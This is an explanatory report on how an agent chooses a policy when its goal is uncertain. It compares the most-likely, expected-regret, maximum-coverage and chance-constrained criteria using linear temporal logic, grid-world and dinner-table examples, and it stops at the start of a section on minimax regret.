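# Choosing a policy when the goal is uncertain: most-likely, regret and chance-constrained criteria

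## The problem: acting on a goal that is only partly known

Planning with an uncertain specification is the problem of choosing how to act when the goal is in doubt. The agent (a robot, say, or a program that makes choices) has several candidate goals, often with a probability attached to each, and has to act before anyone settles which is right. In ordinary planning, by contrast, a designer gives the agent a single goal, and the problem is how to reach it. The subject overlaps with robotics, decision theory and the branch of computer science in which researchers write requirements in formal logic.

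*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) introduces the problem with a robot that learns to set a dinner table by watching people. Every time it has watched, they have put the plates down before the cutlery. This order may be a rule, or the teachers may just have happened to work that way. A robot that puts the fork down first does the job wrong if the order is a rule, but one that insists on plates first rules out many good ways of setting the table if it is not. More watching will not help much if the teachers never vary their order, and the robot still has to set the table.

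### Where the doubt comes from

A specification, which this report also calls a goal, states what the agent's behaviour must achieve or avoid. People can write one down, or a machine can learn one from examples of good behaviour. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes these as the two main ways to get a specification, and both leave some uncertainty about what the goal is.

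Learning a task from examples can leave the goal uncertain, because the same examples can fit different rules. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, recorded 71 demonstrations of table setting by six people and computed a probability for each of many candidate specifications. The true task's only ordering rule was that the large plate go down first, then the small plate, then the bowl. Under one of the two sets of starting assumptions they tried, the most probable specification also required the fork to go down before the spoon. The task had no such rule, but the demonstrators had kept to that order in all but four of the 71 runs.

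Those starting assumptions favoured long chains of ordered steps, which is probably part of the explanation. The size principle may be another part. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) explains that when the data fit both a strict specification and a looser one, the strict one receives the higher likelihood. In the version that Shah, Kamath and colleagues use, each demonstration that fits both doubles the odds in favour of a specification with one extra clause. Five demonstrations with the plates first would therefore turn even odds between "rule" and "coincidence" into 32 to 1 for the rule. That is sensible if teachers who were free to choose the order would have varied it, but badly misleading if they would have put the plates first out of habit.

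The recordings may also be wrong. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with demonstrations corrupted by sensor faults or data loss. The method generates possible true sequences close to each recorded one, and requires at least one of them to fit the formula it learns.

Asking experts instead of watching them raises a different difficulty. In an example from Shah, Li and Shah, two culinary experts may hold strong and opposite opinions about plates and cutlery. It is less clear what a rule's probability would measure here, because neither expert need be mistaken and there may be no hidden "true" rule.

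An instruction in ordinary language can also leave the goal uncertain. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, consider the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The ban on A may apply only to the trip to C or to the whole task. Only the narrow reading allows a route to B that passes through A. Their method keeps both readings and gives the narrow one a probability of about 0.68 and the wide one about 0.32. These probabilities are a grammar parser's scores, rescaled to add up to one, so they are at best indirect evidence of what the speaker wanted. Longer instructions can have more readings, and one of the twelve test sentences has five.

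Sometimes the rules are clear but nobody expects an agent to follow all of them all the time. The workshop abstract *Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications* gives the example of a driver stuck behind a stopped vehicle on a two-lane road. Crossing the solid centreline is against the rules, but passing carefully seems reasonable and safe. The abstract proposes treating the rules as a distribution over formulas, where satisfying all the formulas is enough for safety but not every formula is necessary.

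A designer can also state a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every combination of state and action. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives three reasons why people find this hard. Turning a preference into an exact number is difficult, the designer must do it for every combination of state and action, and people easily confuse how good a state is in itself with how good the later states are. The designer can often give a range for each number, but many different reward functions fit those ranges.

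### Policies, executions and requirements over time

The standard model of choosing actions in sequence is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. An execution is one run of a policy from start to finish. The same policy can produce many different executions because both its choices and the outcomes of its actions may be random.

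In the usual MDP, the reward depends only on the current state and action. This makes it awkward to express a rule about the order in which to set the dinner table, since a finished table looks the same whichever piece was placed first. Stating such a rule requires a language for whole sequences of events, and the usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs.

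LTL starts from plain statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the fork is in place", and adds operators for time:

- "Eventually p", written F p, holds if p is true now or at some later moment.
- "Always p", written G p, holds if p is true at every moment from now on. "Never p" is then G ¬p, always not-p.
- "p until q", written p U q, holds if q is true now or at some later moment and p is true at every moment before that.

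Combining these gives quite rich requirements. For example, "no cutlery until the plates are down" is written ¬cutlery U plates. This also requires the robot to put the plates down at some point, because an "until" formula is true only if its second part eventually becomes true.

Satisfaction is 1 if an execution meets a specification and 0 if it doesn't (Shah, Li and Shah use +1 and −1). It may still be undecided partway through a run. A finite run can show that the robot has satisfied "eventually visit the kitchen" or violated "never enter the closet", but it can't show that the robot will never enter the closet while the robot is still moving. Shah, Li and Shah use only specifications that join one part of each kind, which guarantees that tracking progress on the specification leads to a definite end state.

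The problem becomes an ordinary MDP again if the state includes a record, for each candidate formula, of what the agent still has to do or avoid. For example, the ordering clause drops out of the record once the plates are down. The number of combined records can grow exponentially with the number of candidates, though it is lower in practice when the formulas are related. In a worked case with two formulas, one a stricter version of the other, only 5 of the 12 combinations in a naive count can occur, partly because an execution cannot satisfy the stricter formula and fail the looser one. A standard learning algorithm can then find a policy once a reward is chosen for ending a run with some candidates satisfied and others not.

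### Belief, value and regret

A belief is a probability distribution over candidate specifications, giving the probability that each is the true one. Its support is the set of specifications with a probability above zero. A specification outside the support does not affect the agent's choice, even if it would seem sensible to a person.

Write V(π, φ) for the value of policy π if the true specification is φ. With satisfaction scored 1 or 0, this is just the probability that an execution of π satisfies φ. The regret of π under φ is the gap between the best achievable value and the value π achieves:

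regret(π, φ) = max over π′ of V(π′, φ) − V(π, φ)

Suppose the gripper sometimes drops things, so even the best possible policy obeys the plates-first rule only 95% of the time, and the robot's policy obeys it 60% of the time. The robot's regret under that rule is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. It is not penalized for the 5% that no policy could avoid. Regan and Boutilier, who define regret for reward functions in the same way, see it as an advantage that a policy is penalized under a given reward function only if some other policy would have done better under that function.

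Regret is defined for one policy under one specification. If an agent is considering three candidate specifications, each policy has three regret values, and the rules for choosing a policy differ in how they use those values.

### Doubt about the goal is not doubt about the world

In all the cases above, the doubt is about what counts as success, so the problem would remain even if the world were perfectly predictable. Much of the planning literature instead assumes a known goal and an uncertain world. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) give the robot a task such as "first go to region 1, then go to region 2" but only probabilistic information about where the regions are. In *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) also fix the goal, but are uncertain about how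 the world responds. Tumova and colleagues discuss uncertainty as an obstacle to using these methods on real robots, and attribute it to noisy perception, outside disturbances such as underwater currents, and physical contact that is hard to model.

An agent can face both kinds of uncertainty at once, as the robot with the clumsy gripper does, but it can't resolve them in the same way. A robot that drives to where it expects region 1 can check with its sensors whether it was right, but one that puts the fork down first can't tell from the table whether that was allowed. Regan and Boutilier make the same point about rewards: an agent can observe how states change, but outside very specific settings it can't observe the reward function, so information about rewards has to come from the user.

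An agent may also have probabilities for the candidate goals, or only a list of them. The two readings of "while avoiding A" form a belief when they are given probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32, and are only a set of candidates without them. Regan and Boutilier work with a set. Their agent knows an upper and a lower bound for each reward, and every reward function within the bounds is possible, with none assumed to be more likely than another. One can always turn a belief into a set by keeping the candidates with nonzero probability and dropping the numbers. Turning a set into a belief requires a source of probabilities, and a parser's scores or a doubling rule for demonstrations may not be reliable.

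### Two examples on a small grid

To compare ways of choosing a policy, Shah, Li and Shah use a toy world with five places: a start S in the centre and four corners, T0, W0, W1 and W2. From any place the agent can head for any other corner. Every candidate specification requires it to avoid T0. It may also have to visit W corners, but it is uncertain which ones. Two of their beliefs about the specification are useful throughout this report.

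| Example | Candidate specification | In LTL | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | Never enter T0; visit W0 | G ¬T0 ∧ F W0 | 0.40 |
| Overlapping | Never enter T0; visit W1 | G ¬T0 ∧ F W1 | 0.25 |
| Overlapping | Never enter T0; visit W2 | G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 | 0.35 |
| Conflicting | Never enter T0; visit W1 but never W2 | G ¬T0 ∧ G ¬W2 ∧ F W1 | 0.05 |
| Conflicting | Never enter T0; visit W0 but never W2 | G ¬T0 ∧ G ¬W2 ∧ F W0 | 0.15 |
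| Conflicting | Never enter T0; visit W2 | G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 | 0.80 |

In the overlapping example, one execution can satisfy all three candidates because none of them forbids a visit that another requires. In the conflicting example, the first two candidates are compatible, but both forbid the visit to W2 that the third requires.

The conflicting example needs a small correction. Shah, Li and Shah print the W1 formula twice, once with probability 0.05 and once with 0.15, but their prose shows that one of the two should require W0. An earlier workshop poster by Shah and Shah (2019), *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications*, has three different formulas and numbers the places from 1 instead of 0. Shifting its labels down by one gives the formula for W0 a probability of 0.15 and the formula for W1 a probability of 0.05, as in the table.

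### What it could mean to satisfy a belief

With a single formula, success has one meaning: the execution satisfies it or it does not. With a belief over several formulas there is no such agreed meaning, and Shah and Shah put the question on their poster in so many words. An execution that satisfies two candidates out of three has succeeded by some standards and failed by others. The main proposals are these:

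- Under the most-likely criterion, the agent picks the specification with the highest probability and optimises for it alone.
- Under maximum coverage, it satisfies as many of the candidates as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- Under expected regret, it minimises regret averaged over the belief; Shah, Li and Shah call this "minimum regret", although the quantity is an average.
- Under minimax regret, it chooses the policy whose largest regret over all the candidates is smallest.
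- Under maximin, it chooses the policy whose lowest value over all the candidates is highest.
- Under a chance constraint, it must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the tolerance δ is the largest probability of failure that the designer will accept.

Shah, Li and Shah propose four of these (most likely, maximum coverage, expected regret and the chance constraint). They regard each as a reasonable reading and say the choice depends on the application. Regan and Boutilier argue for minimax regret over maximin. The six criteria need different information. Maximum coverage, minimax regret and maximin need only the set of candidates, without probabilities. The most-likely criterion needs to know only which candidate is most probable, so in the conflicting example the agent would act the same whether the visit to W2 had a probability of 0.8 or 0.5. Expected regret and the chance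 constraint use the probabilities themselves, so any errors in the probabilities carry over into their results.

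## Acting on the most likely specification

The simplest way to act on a belief is to pick the candidate with the highest probability and plan as if it were certain. The most-likely criterion has two steps:

φ\* = the specification φ with the largest P(φ)

choose the policy π that maximises V(π, φ\*)

P(φ) is the probability of φ under the belief, and V is the probability of satisfaction, as before. Shah, Li and Shah turn this into a reward of +1 for a run that satisfies φ\* and −1 for any other run. If two candidates tie for most likely, the designer has to add a tie-breaking rule.

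### The two grid examples

In the overlapping example, the top candidate is "never enter T0; visit W0", with probability 0.4. Any run that visits W0 and avoids T0 is therefore perfect by this criterion. The agent that Shah, Li and Shah trained on this reward always went to W0 but might or might not visit W1 and W2.

| Places visited (never T0) | Satisfies the most likely specification? | Probability of satisfying the true one |
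|---|---|---|
| W0 | Yes | 0.40 |
| W0 and W1 | Yes | 0.65 |
| W0 and W2 | Yes | 0.75 |
| W0, W1 and W2 | Yes | 1.00 |
| W1 and W2 | No | 0.60 |

The first four runs earn the same reward, although their chances of satisfying the true specification range from 0.4 to 1. The last run counts as a failure, even though it is more likely than the first to satisfy that specification.

In the conflicting example, the most likely candidate is "never enter T0; visit W2", with a probability of 0.8. The agent visits W2 and so violates the other two candidates, which both forbid that visit. This is the best it can do, because a run that avoids W2 can satisfy only those two, and their combined probability is 0.2.

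The same reasoning applies whenever the top candidate has more than half the probability and the agent can be sure of satisfying it. A run that fails the top candidate is then less than 50% likely to be right, so the best run must satisfy it. If the top candidate has less than half the probability, the best run may fail it. Suppose the probabilities in the conflicting example were 0.4 for visiting W2 and 0.3 for each of the other two candidates. The agent would still visit W2 and succeed with probability 0.4, but it could succeed with probability 0.6 by skipping W2 and visiting both W0 and W1.

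### The case for planning for one goal

The clearest advantage of planning for only the most likely formula is that it takes less computation. In the dinner-table experiment of Shah, Li and Shah, tracking progress on all 25 candidate formulas took 3,025 states, while tracking the most likely formula alone took 193. The planner has to combine these with the 256 possible states of the table, which gives 774,400 states for the full belief and 49,408 for the single formula. Existing methods for planning with one LTL formula also work unchanged.

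A single goal is also easier to explain and check. A person can read one formula, say whether it is what they meant, and watch a run to see whether the robot complied. A run that satisfies some candidates, fails others and earns a reward of 0.4 is harder to interpret.

The third argument is that the agent can lose little by acting on φ\* when φ\* holds nearly all the probability. Let p be the probability of φ\*. If φ\* is true, no other policy has a higher chance of success than the one the agent has chosen. If φ\* is false, another policy's chance of success can be higher by at most 1, the difference between certain success and certain failure. So no other policy can raise the overall chance of satisfying the true specification by more than 1 − p, which is 0.02 when p = 0.98.

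The two grid examples show how much the loss can vary within this limit. In the conflicting example, the limit is 0.2 and the actual loss is zero. In the overlapping example, the limit is 0.6, and an agent that visits only W0 loses the full 0.6.

Shah, Li and Shah recommend the criterion roughly when a few formulas are likely, many others are unlikely, and there isn't much time or computing power. They also note that all their criteria agree when the most probable formula is the strictest, since satisfying it satisfies the rest. The size principle favors stricter formulas when beliefs are learned, but the strictest doesn't always become the most probable, as the dinner table example below shows.

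### As-if optimisation and the large-sample argument

Economists take the same shortcut when they estimate an unknown quantity from data and then choose as if the estimate were exact. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls this as-if optimisation, or "plug-in" or "two-step" decision making. In his notation, the data ψ yield an estimate s(ψ) of the true state of the world, and the planner chooses the action c that maximises welfare w(c, s(ψ)). If the unknown state is the true specification and the estimate is the most probable candidate, as-if optimisation is the most-likely criterion.

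People use as-if optimisation partly because it is easier to compute than the alternatives, though Manski does not accept this as a justification. Another reason is that the work is often divided between researchers, who see the data and publish an estimate, and a planner, who sees only the estimate. A robot's planner is in the same position if the program that learns from demonstrations passes on one formula instead of a belief over possible formulas.

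The economist Trygve Haavelmo questioned this practice in 1944, writing that the "seemingly logical 'two-step' procedure" may not be very efficient. He proposed comparing prediction rules by how they perform in every state that might be the true one. But he warned that this would involve heavy algebra, and sketched an as-if solution after all.

The usual defence is that the estimate will be right if there is enough data. Statisticians call an estimate consistent if it converges on the truth as the sample grows, and an action that is optimal for the estimate should then become optimal for the truth. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, restates this in terms of regret and distinguishes two versions:

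- **Pointwise consistency:** in each possible state, regret goes to zero as the sample grows.
- **Uniform consistency:** the largest regret across all possible states goes to zero as the sample grows.

The difference matters because some states may need far more data than others. Suppose a robot starts with even odds on two goals, and no execution can satisfy both. A user gives it independent hints, each of which points to the right goal with probability r, where r is greater than 0.5. The robot acts on the goal with more hints, since that goal is more probable. After 101 hints, it chooses the wrong goal about 2% of the time if r is 0.6 and about 42% of the time if r is 0.51.

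The robot's rule is pointwise consistent, meaning that for any fixed r above one half, enough hints make the error as small as one likes. It is not uniformly consistent, because for any number of hints, the error stays near 50% if r is close enough to one half. A designer who doesn't know r therefore can't say how many hints are enough.

Even uniform consistency only describes how a rule behaves as the sample size goes to infinity, so a designer cannot use it to judge how well the rule works after five or thirty demonstrations. Manski therefore treats large-sample arguments as only suggestive, and says that one should evaluate a rule by its performance at the sample size one has.

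Sometimes more data would not help. If doctors choose which patients get which treatment, the treatment with better recorded results may be the worse one, and Manski shows that the maximum regret from trusting those results need not fall to zero, however many patients there are. A robot has a similar problem if its teachers always do things in the same order.

Acting as if the best estimate were correct works well in some settings. After a randomised trial of two treatments, a doctor can pick the one with the better average result, and in common trial designs this comes close to minimising the largest regret. Mistakes are most likely when the treatments are almost equally good, which is also when choosing the wrong one does the least harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to candidate goals, because two specifications can be almost equally probable and still require opposite actions.

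A more recent result in favour of acting on estimates comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies a learner that acts directly on its current estimates, without correcting for their uncertainty. The learner's total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than the logarithm of T, so its average shortfall per round goes to zero. This matches the guarantees for earlier methods, which use optimistic or pessimistic estimates.

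However, the proof relies on a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy (KL-regularisation). The paper calls acting directly on estimates "typically undesirable" in standard reinforcement learning. The penalty limits how much the learner's estimate can change its policy, and each round brings new feedback that can correct the estimate. A robot that has one table to set and a fixed belief about the rules has neither safeguard, so I don't expect the result to apply to it.

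### The most likely specification can be probably false

The most likely specification is only more likely than each of the others. With 25 candidates, its probability could be just over 4%, and the agent would then be planning for a goal that has almost a 96% chance of being wrong.

The dinner-table belief was less extreme than that, but the same problem arose. Shah, Li and Shah used a belief learned from 30 demonstrations, which they chose because it was the most uncertain about the true specification. The three most probable formulas were needed to reach a total probability of 0.7, and the top four to reach 0.9, so the top formula's probability was between about 0.23 and 0.6. The true specification was only the fourth most likely.

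The most likely formula was therefore false, because it left out an ordering rule in the true specification. The robot that planned for it violated the specification in 8 of its 20 runs. The other 12 runs suggest that a false formula can still be a fairly good guide, but the robot followed the missing rule in those runs only by chance, since its formula did not require it.

Which candidate comes first can also depend on bookkeeping, because splitting one hypothesis into several similar ones divides its probability among them.

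### Cheap hedges and unequal stakes

An agent can often protect itself against being wrong about the goal while giving up little or nothing, but the most-likely criterion gives it no reason to do so. In the overlapping example, the agent can satisfy every candidate specification by visiting W1 and W2 as well as W0.

The run that visits only W0 is therefore weakly dominated in the decision-theoretic sense, meaning that another run does at least as well under every candidate specification and better under some. Manski describes avoiding dominated choices as "close to universally accepted". The most-likely criterion permits this dominated choice because it ranks all runs that satisfy φ\* equally.

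One repair is to break those ties in favour of the run that does best under the remaining candidates, which would send the agent to all three places. But the planner would have to keep track of the other candidates again, which gives up much of the computational saving. The repair also works only when the ties are exact. Shah, Li and Shah trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward loses 5% of its value for each step of delay. Two detours on the way to W0 would reduce the value of reaching W0 to about 0.90. That removes the tie, and the agent earns more reward by skipping W1 and W2.

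The same thing happens when a looser candidate is more probable than a stricter one. In another example from Shah, Li and Shah, the agent must avoid T0 and visit W2 (probability 0.7), or must also visit W1 first (0.3). Going straight to W2 succeeds with probability 0.7. Stopping at W1 on the way takes one more step and satisfies both candidates, but the most likely specification does not require it.

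Some hedges lower the chance of satisfying the most likely specification, which raises the question of stakes. Philosophers have discussed this question in the context of moral uncertainty, where the rule called My Favourite Theory says that someone unsure which moral theory is correct should follow the one they find most credible. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) presents the standard objection with an example that also works for specifications if its values are divided by five and read as probabilities of satisfaction. Suppose specification A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. A bold policy satisfies A for certain but B only with probability 0.2, while a cautious policy satisfies each with probability 0.8. The most-likely criterion selects the bold policy, even though its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.8 for the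 cautious policy.

Defenders of My Favourite Theory reply that different moral theories have no common unit of value, so it makes no sense to say that more is at stake under B. This reply is much weaker for specifications, because satisfaction has the same 0-to-1 scale under every candidate.

Gustafsson developed versions of the rule with Torpman but now rejects it because of an argument that doesn't require a common unit. Suppose A and B start out equally probable, and the agent is about to get news that will raise the probability of one of them to 0.6. If A becomes more probable, the agent faces the choice above. If B does, the agent faces the same choice with A and B swapped. An agent that follows the rule will take the bold option either way.

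If A is true, the news will favour A with probability 0.6, so the agent's chance of success is again 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. By symmetry, it is also 0.68 if B is true. Always taking the cautious option would give 0.8 in both cases. The agent can therefore work out before the news arrives that its rule will give it a lower chance of success, whichever specification is true. Gustafsson acknowledges that it is a little odd for the available options to depend on the news, and he gives a more complex case without this feature.

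The argument applies to an agent that switches goals whenever the ranking changes. An agent that picks φ\* once and keeps it for the whole run, as in the setup of Shah, Li and Shah, avoids the problem. No other policy does better than its policy if φ\* is true, so none can beat it under every candidate.

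## Averaging over specifications: expected regret

An agent doesn't have to bet on one candidate. It can weight each candidate by its probability and choose the policy with the highest weighted satisfaction:

choose the policy π that maximises Σ P(φ) V(π, φ)

The sum runs over every specification in the support. If the belief is accurate, the sum is the probability that a run of π satisfies the true specification.

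Shah, Li and Shah call this criterion "minimum regret". They score a run +1 for satisfying the true specification and −1 for violating it, so a run with probability p of satisfying it earns a reward of 2p − 1. A reward of 0.4 corresponds to p = 0.7, and a reward of 0 corresponds to p = 0.5. The run with the highest reward is also the run with the highest p.

### Why this minimises expected regret

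Averaging the regret of π over the belief gives:

Σ P(φ) regret(π, φ) = Σ P(φ) [max over π′ of V(π′, φ)] − Σ P(φ) V(π, φ)

The first sum on the right does not depend on π, so the policy that maximises the second sum also minimises expected regret.

Suppose the robot with the clumsy gripper assigns a probability of 0.6 to the plates-first rule and 0.4 to any order being acceptable. The best policy for the rule succeeds 95% of the time, and if any order is acceptable, the robot can always succeed. The first sum is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.97, whichever policy the robot follows. A policy with an expected satisfaction of 0.90 has an expected regret of 0.07, and one with 0.80 has 0.17.

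The proof doesn't rely on the goals being logical formulas. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) gives the same argument for a single choice among actions with uncertain payoffs. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a learner that chooses which situations to ask an expert about.

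If the candidates are reward functions, the agent can average them before it plans. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best policy for the average reward function also minimises the expected loss. This works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in the states it visits, and the weights depend only on the policy and the environment. Their theorem covers several ways of combining losses across starting states, but the proof supports it when the losses are added or there is only one starting state, not in general.

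### Expected regret is not minimax regret

The name "minimum regret" is easy to confuse with minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage presented in 1951 (though he did not endorse it, according to Regan and Boutilier). Minimax regret ranks policies only by their largest regret, while the criterion of Shah, Li and Shah is the ordinary Bayesian rule of maximising expected value. They mention minimax regret only when describing earlier work by Regan and Boutilier.

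"Bayesian regret" is also ambiguous. Some researchers use it for the average regret, but Petrik and colleagues mostly use it for a level that regret stays below with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They call the average "expected Bayes regret".

### The two grid examples

In the overlapping example, a run that visits W0, W1 and W2 satisfies every candidate, so its expected regret is zero. Skipping W1, the least likely of the three, would raise it to 0.25. The agent that Shah, Li and Shah trained on this criterion visited all three places in every possible order.

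In the conflicting example, every candidate is achievable on its own, but some regret is unavoidable:

| Places visited (never T0) | Regret if the W1 formula is true (0.05) | Regret if the W0 formula is true (0.15) | Regret if the W2 formula is true (0.80) | Expected regret | Formulas satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| W0 and W1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| W0 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |

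The agent visits W2 and succeeds with probability 0.8, compared with 0.2 if it visits W0 and W1 instead. Choosing between these two options with a fair coin would succeed with probability 0.5. Randomising can never give a better average than the better option, because the value of a mixture lies between the values of its parts.

The most-likely criterion also sends the agent to W2 here. The two criteria differ in the earlier variant with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where minimising expected regret sends the agent to W0 and W1 instead.

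Maximum coverage picks W0 and W1 in the conflicting example because that run satisfies two of the three formulas, although the chance that either is the true one is only 0.2. Maximum coverage is the same as minimising expected regret with a probability of one third for each candidate.

That seems a poor way to treat a belief about one true goal. It makes more sense if each formula is a different expert's requirement, because the count is then the number of experts the agent satisfies. Shah, Li and Shah recommend maximum coverage for that case. An earlier workshop paper, Shah and Shah's *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, gives the example of a driver in a cramped parking garage who can't follow every rule of the road but should still follow as many as possible.

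### Turning a belief into an ordinary MDP

To minimise expected regret, a planner has to track every candidate formula during the run. Shah, Li and Shah show how to build this tracking into an ordinary MDP, using the two-formula case from the previous section. The looser formula (probability 0.7) requires the agent to avoid T0 and visit W2, and the stricter formula (probability 0.3) also requires it to visit W1 before W2.

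The construction has four steps.

1. Track what remains of each formula. After every move, the planner rewrites the formula as the requirement that still applies. A visit to W1 removes the ordering clause from the stricter formula, and a later visit to W2 leaves only "never enter T0", which the planner treats as satisfied. The stricter formula can be in four conditions: untouched, waiting for W2 only, satisfied or failed. The looser one has three: waiting for W2, satisfied or failed.

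2. Combine the records. A combined record shows what remains of both formulas, and each move updates both parts at once. There are 4 × 3 = 12 combinations on paper. The planner starts from the initial record and adds only those that some sequence of events can produce, which gives five. Two are unfinished (the start, and the record after a visit to W1) and three are final.

3. Attach a reward to each final record. A record is final when each formula has either been satisfied or failed, and the reward is the probability-weighted sum of +1s and −1s.

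4. Combine the records with the environment. Each state of the finished MDP consists of the agent's place on the grid and the current record. Moves may have random outcomes, but once the agent has arrived somewhere, the next record follows with certainty.

If the agent visits W1 and then W2, it satisfies both formulas and earns 1.0. If it goes to W2 first, it satisfies only the looser formula and earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it enters T0 before finishing, it fails both and earns −1.0. The detour through W1 is worthwhile even with the discount factor of 0.95, because it reduces the reward only to 0.95. The agent would skip W1 only if the stricter formula had a probability below 0.025.

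The same construction works for the other criteria in the paper, which only change the rewards on the final records:

| Final record | Expected regret | Maximum coverage | Most likely | Chance constraint, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both formulas satisfied | 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Only the looser formula satisfied | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Both formulas failed | −1.0 | −2 | −1 | −0.7 |

The most-likely criterion and this chance constraint both drop the stricter formula, so they give the first two records the same reward. A planner can therefore leave that formula out and build a smaller MDP.

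A requirement can stay open forever. In the conflicting example, an agent that visits W0 and W1 and then avoids W2 never settles the formula that requires a visit to W2. Its record never becomes final, so it never earns a reward. One remedy is to set a time limit and count any visit still outstanding as a failure.

The larger difficulty is how quickly the number of records grows. In the overlapping example, each formula can be waiting, satisfied or failed, which gives 27 combinations. Only nine can occur: one for each of the eight sets of places the agent might have visited, and one for failure by entering T0. Each further "visit this place" formula roughly doubles the number of combinations that can occur, so 25 such formulas would need more than 33 million records.

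Related formulas need far fewer records. Shah and Shah combine "visit a and b" with "visit b". Only four of the eight records can occur, because a visit to b counts towards both formulas at once. Overlap also kept the dinner-table belief down to 3,025 records.

The construction also lets an agent learn more from each move. When the robot puts down a plate, the planner can work out how that event would have changed every possible record, and update its estimates for all of them. Shah, Li and Shah trained agents on the dinner table ten times with these extra updates and ten times without. The agents with the updates learned faster and varied less between runs.

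### The case for averaging over a learned belief

Shah, Li and Shah consider expected regret the natural criterion when the belief comes from Bayesian inference on demonstrations. The inference weights each candidate goal by how well it fits the evidence, and averaging uses all of these weights. If the probabilities are accurate across many tasks, so that goals with a probability of 0.7 are the true ones about 70% of the time, no other rule will succeed more often in the long run.

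The rule also avoids two weaknesses of the most-likely criterion. First, it never selects a weakly dominated policy. Every candidate in the support has positive probability, so a policy that does better under one candidate and no worse under the rest has a higher average. Second, it accounts for how much a policy gives up under the less likely candidates. In the example adapted from Gustafsson, it selects the cautious policy over the bold one.

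Ramachandran and Amir make a similar argument about learning rewards from an expert's behaviour. In their example, the expert keeps returning to a state from which the next move leads at random to one of three states. The expert could value any of the three, so the belief about the rewards has several peaks. They argue that the average represents such a belief better than its highest peak does.

They also tested averaging on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, where its policies lost much less value than those from an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. They prove that the earlier algorithm amounts to choosing the single most probable reward function if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known and the starting assumptions favour rewards near zero. This is some evidence for averaging, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the two methods made different starting assumptions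 and the simulated experts were not quite optimal.

Choi and Kim showed that the best policy for the average reward can be inconsistent with what the expert did, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The average may include infinitely many reward functions that don't fit the demonstrations, each with a little weight. This problem matters less for a belief over formulas learned by the method in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, because a single demonstration that violates a formula reduces that formula's likelihood to almost nothing.

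Another problem is that averaging favours strict formulas even when they are unlikely. If the looser formula in the two-formula case is the true one, the detour through W1 needlessly limits the agent's freedom.

### Unlikely but grave specifications

Minimising expected regret can produce a policy that is certain to violate some of the candidate formulas, such as the two in the conflicting example that forbid a visit to W2. Suppose they forbid it because someone may be working on the floor there, while the third formula only requires a parcel to reach W2. Most people would not accept a 20% chance that the visit endangers someone in return for an 80% chance of a successful delivery.

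The trouble here comes more from the scoring than from the averaging. Shah, Li and Shah score every formula +1 or −1, so failing to deliver a parcel counts as much as injuring a person. A designer could instead weight each formula by its importance, w(φ), and maximise Σ P(φ) w(φ) V(π, φ). The equivalence proof still holds if regret is weighted the same way, and the compiled MDP needs only new rewards on its final records. With a weight of 1 on the delivery and w on each of the two bans, the agent avoids W2 when 0.2w > 0.8, or w > 4.

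The designer still needs a source for the weights. Demonstrations are evidence of which rules the teachers follow, but a teacher who always avoids W2 reveals little about how bad a visit would be. The weights also have to be very large for improbable bans. If the bans had a combined probability of 0.001, w would have to be more than 999 before the agent stayed away, and at 0.0001, more than 9,999. A small error in such a probability can therefore reverse the decision, and no weight can make the agent obey a ban that the belief leaves out.

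## Minimising the worst-case regret

Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret across the candidate goals is smallest. An agent can use it with only a list of those goals, whereas minimising expected regret also requires a probability for each one.

### From Wald's maximin to Savage's regret

The rule grew out of maximin, an idea that the statistician Abraham Wald borrowed from John von Neumann's theory of games and introduced to decision theory. Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* dates that introduction to the 1940s. As *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains, the decision maker treats Nature as an opponent who answers every choice with the worst possible outcome. The safe choice is then the option whose worst outcome is best.

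Maximin works badly when one possible circumstance is bad whatever the decision maker does. Every option's worst outcome then comes from that circumstance, so how well an option does elsewhere hardly matters. Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, presented an alternative that avoids this by comparing each outcome with the best one available in the same circumstance.

### The definition in three stages

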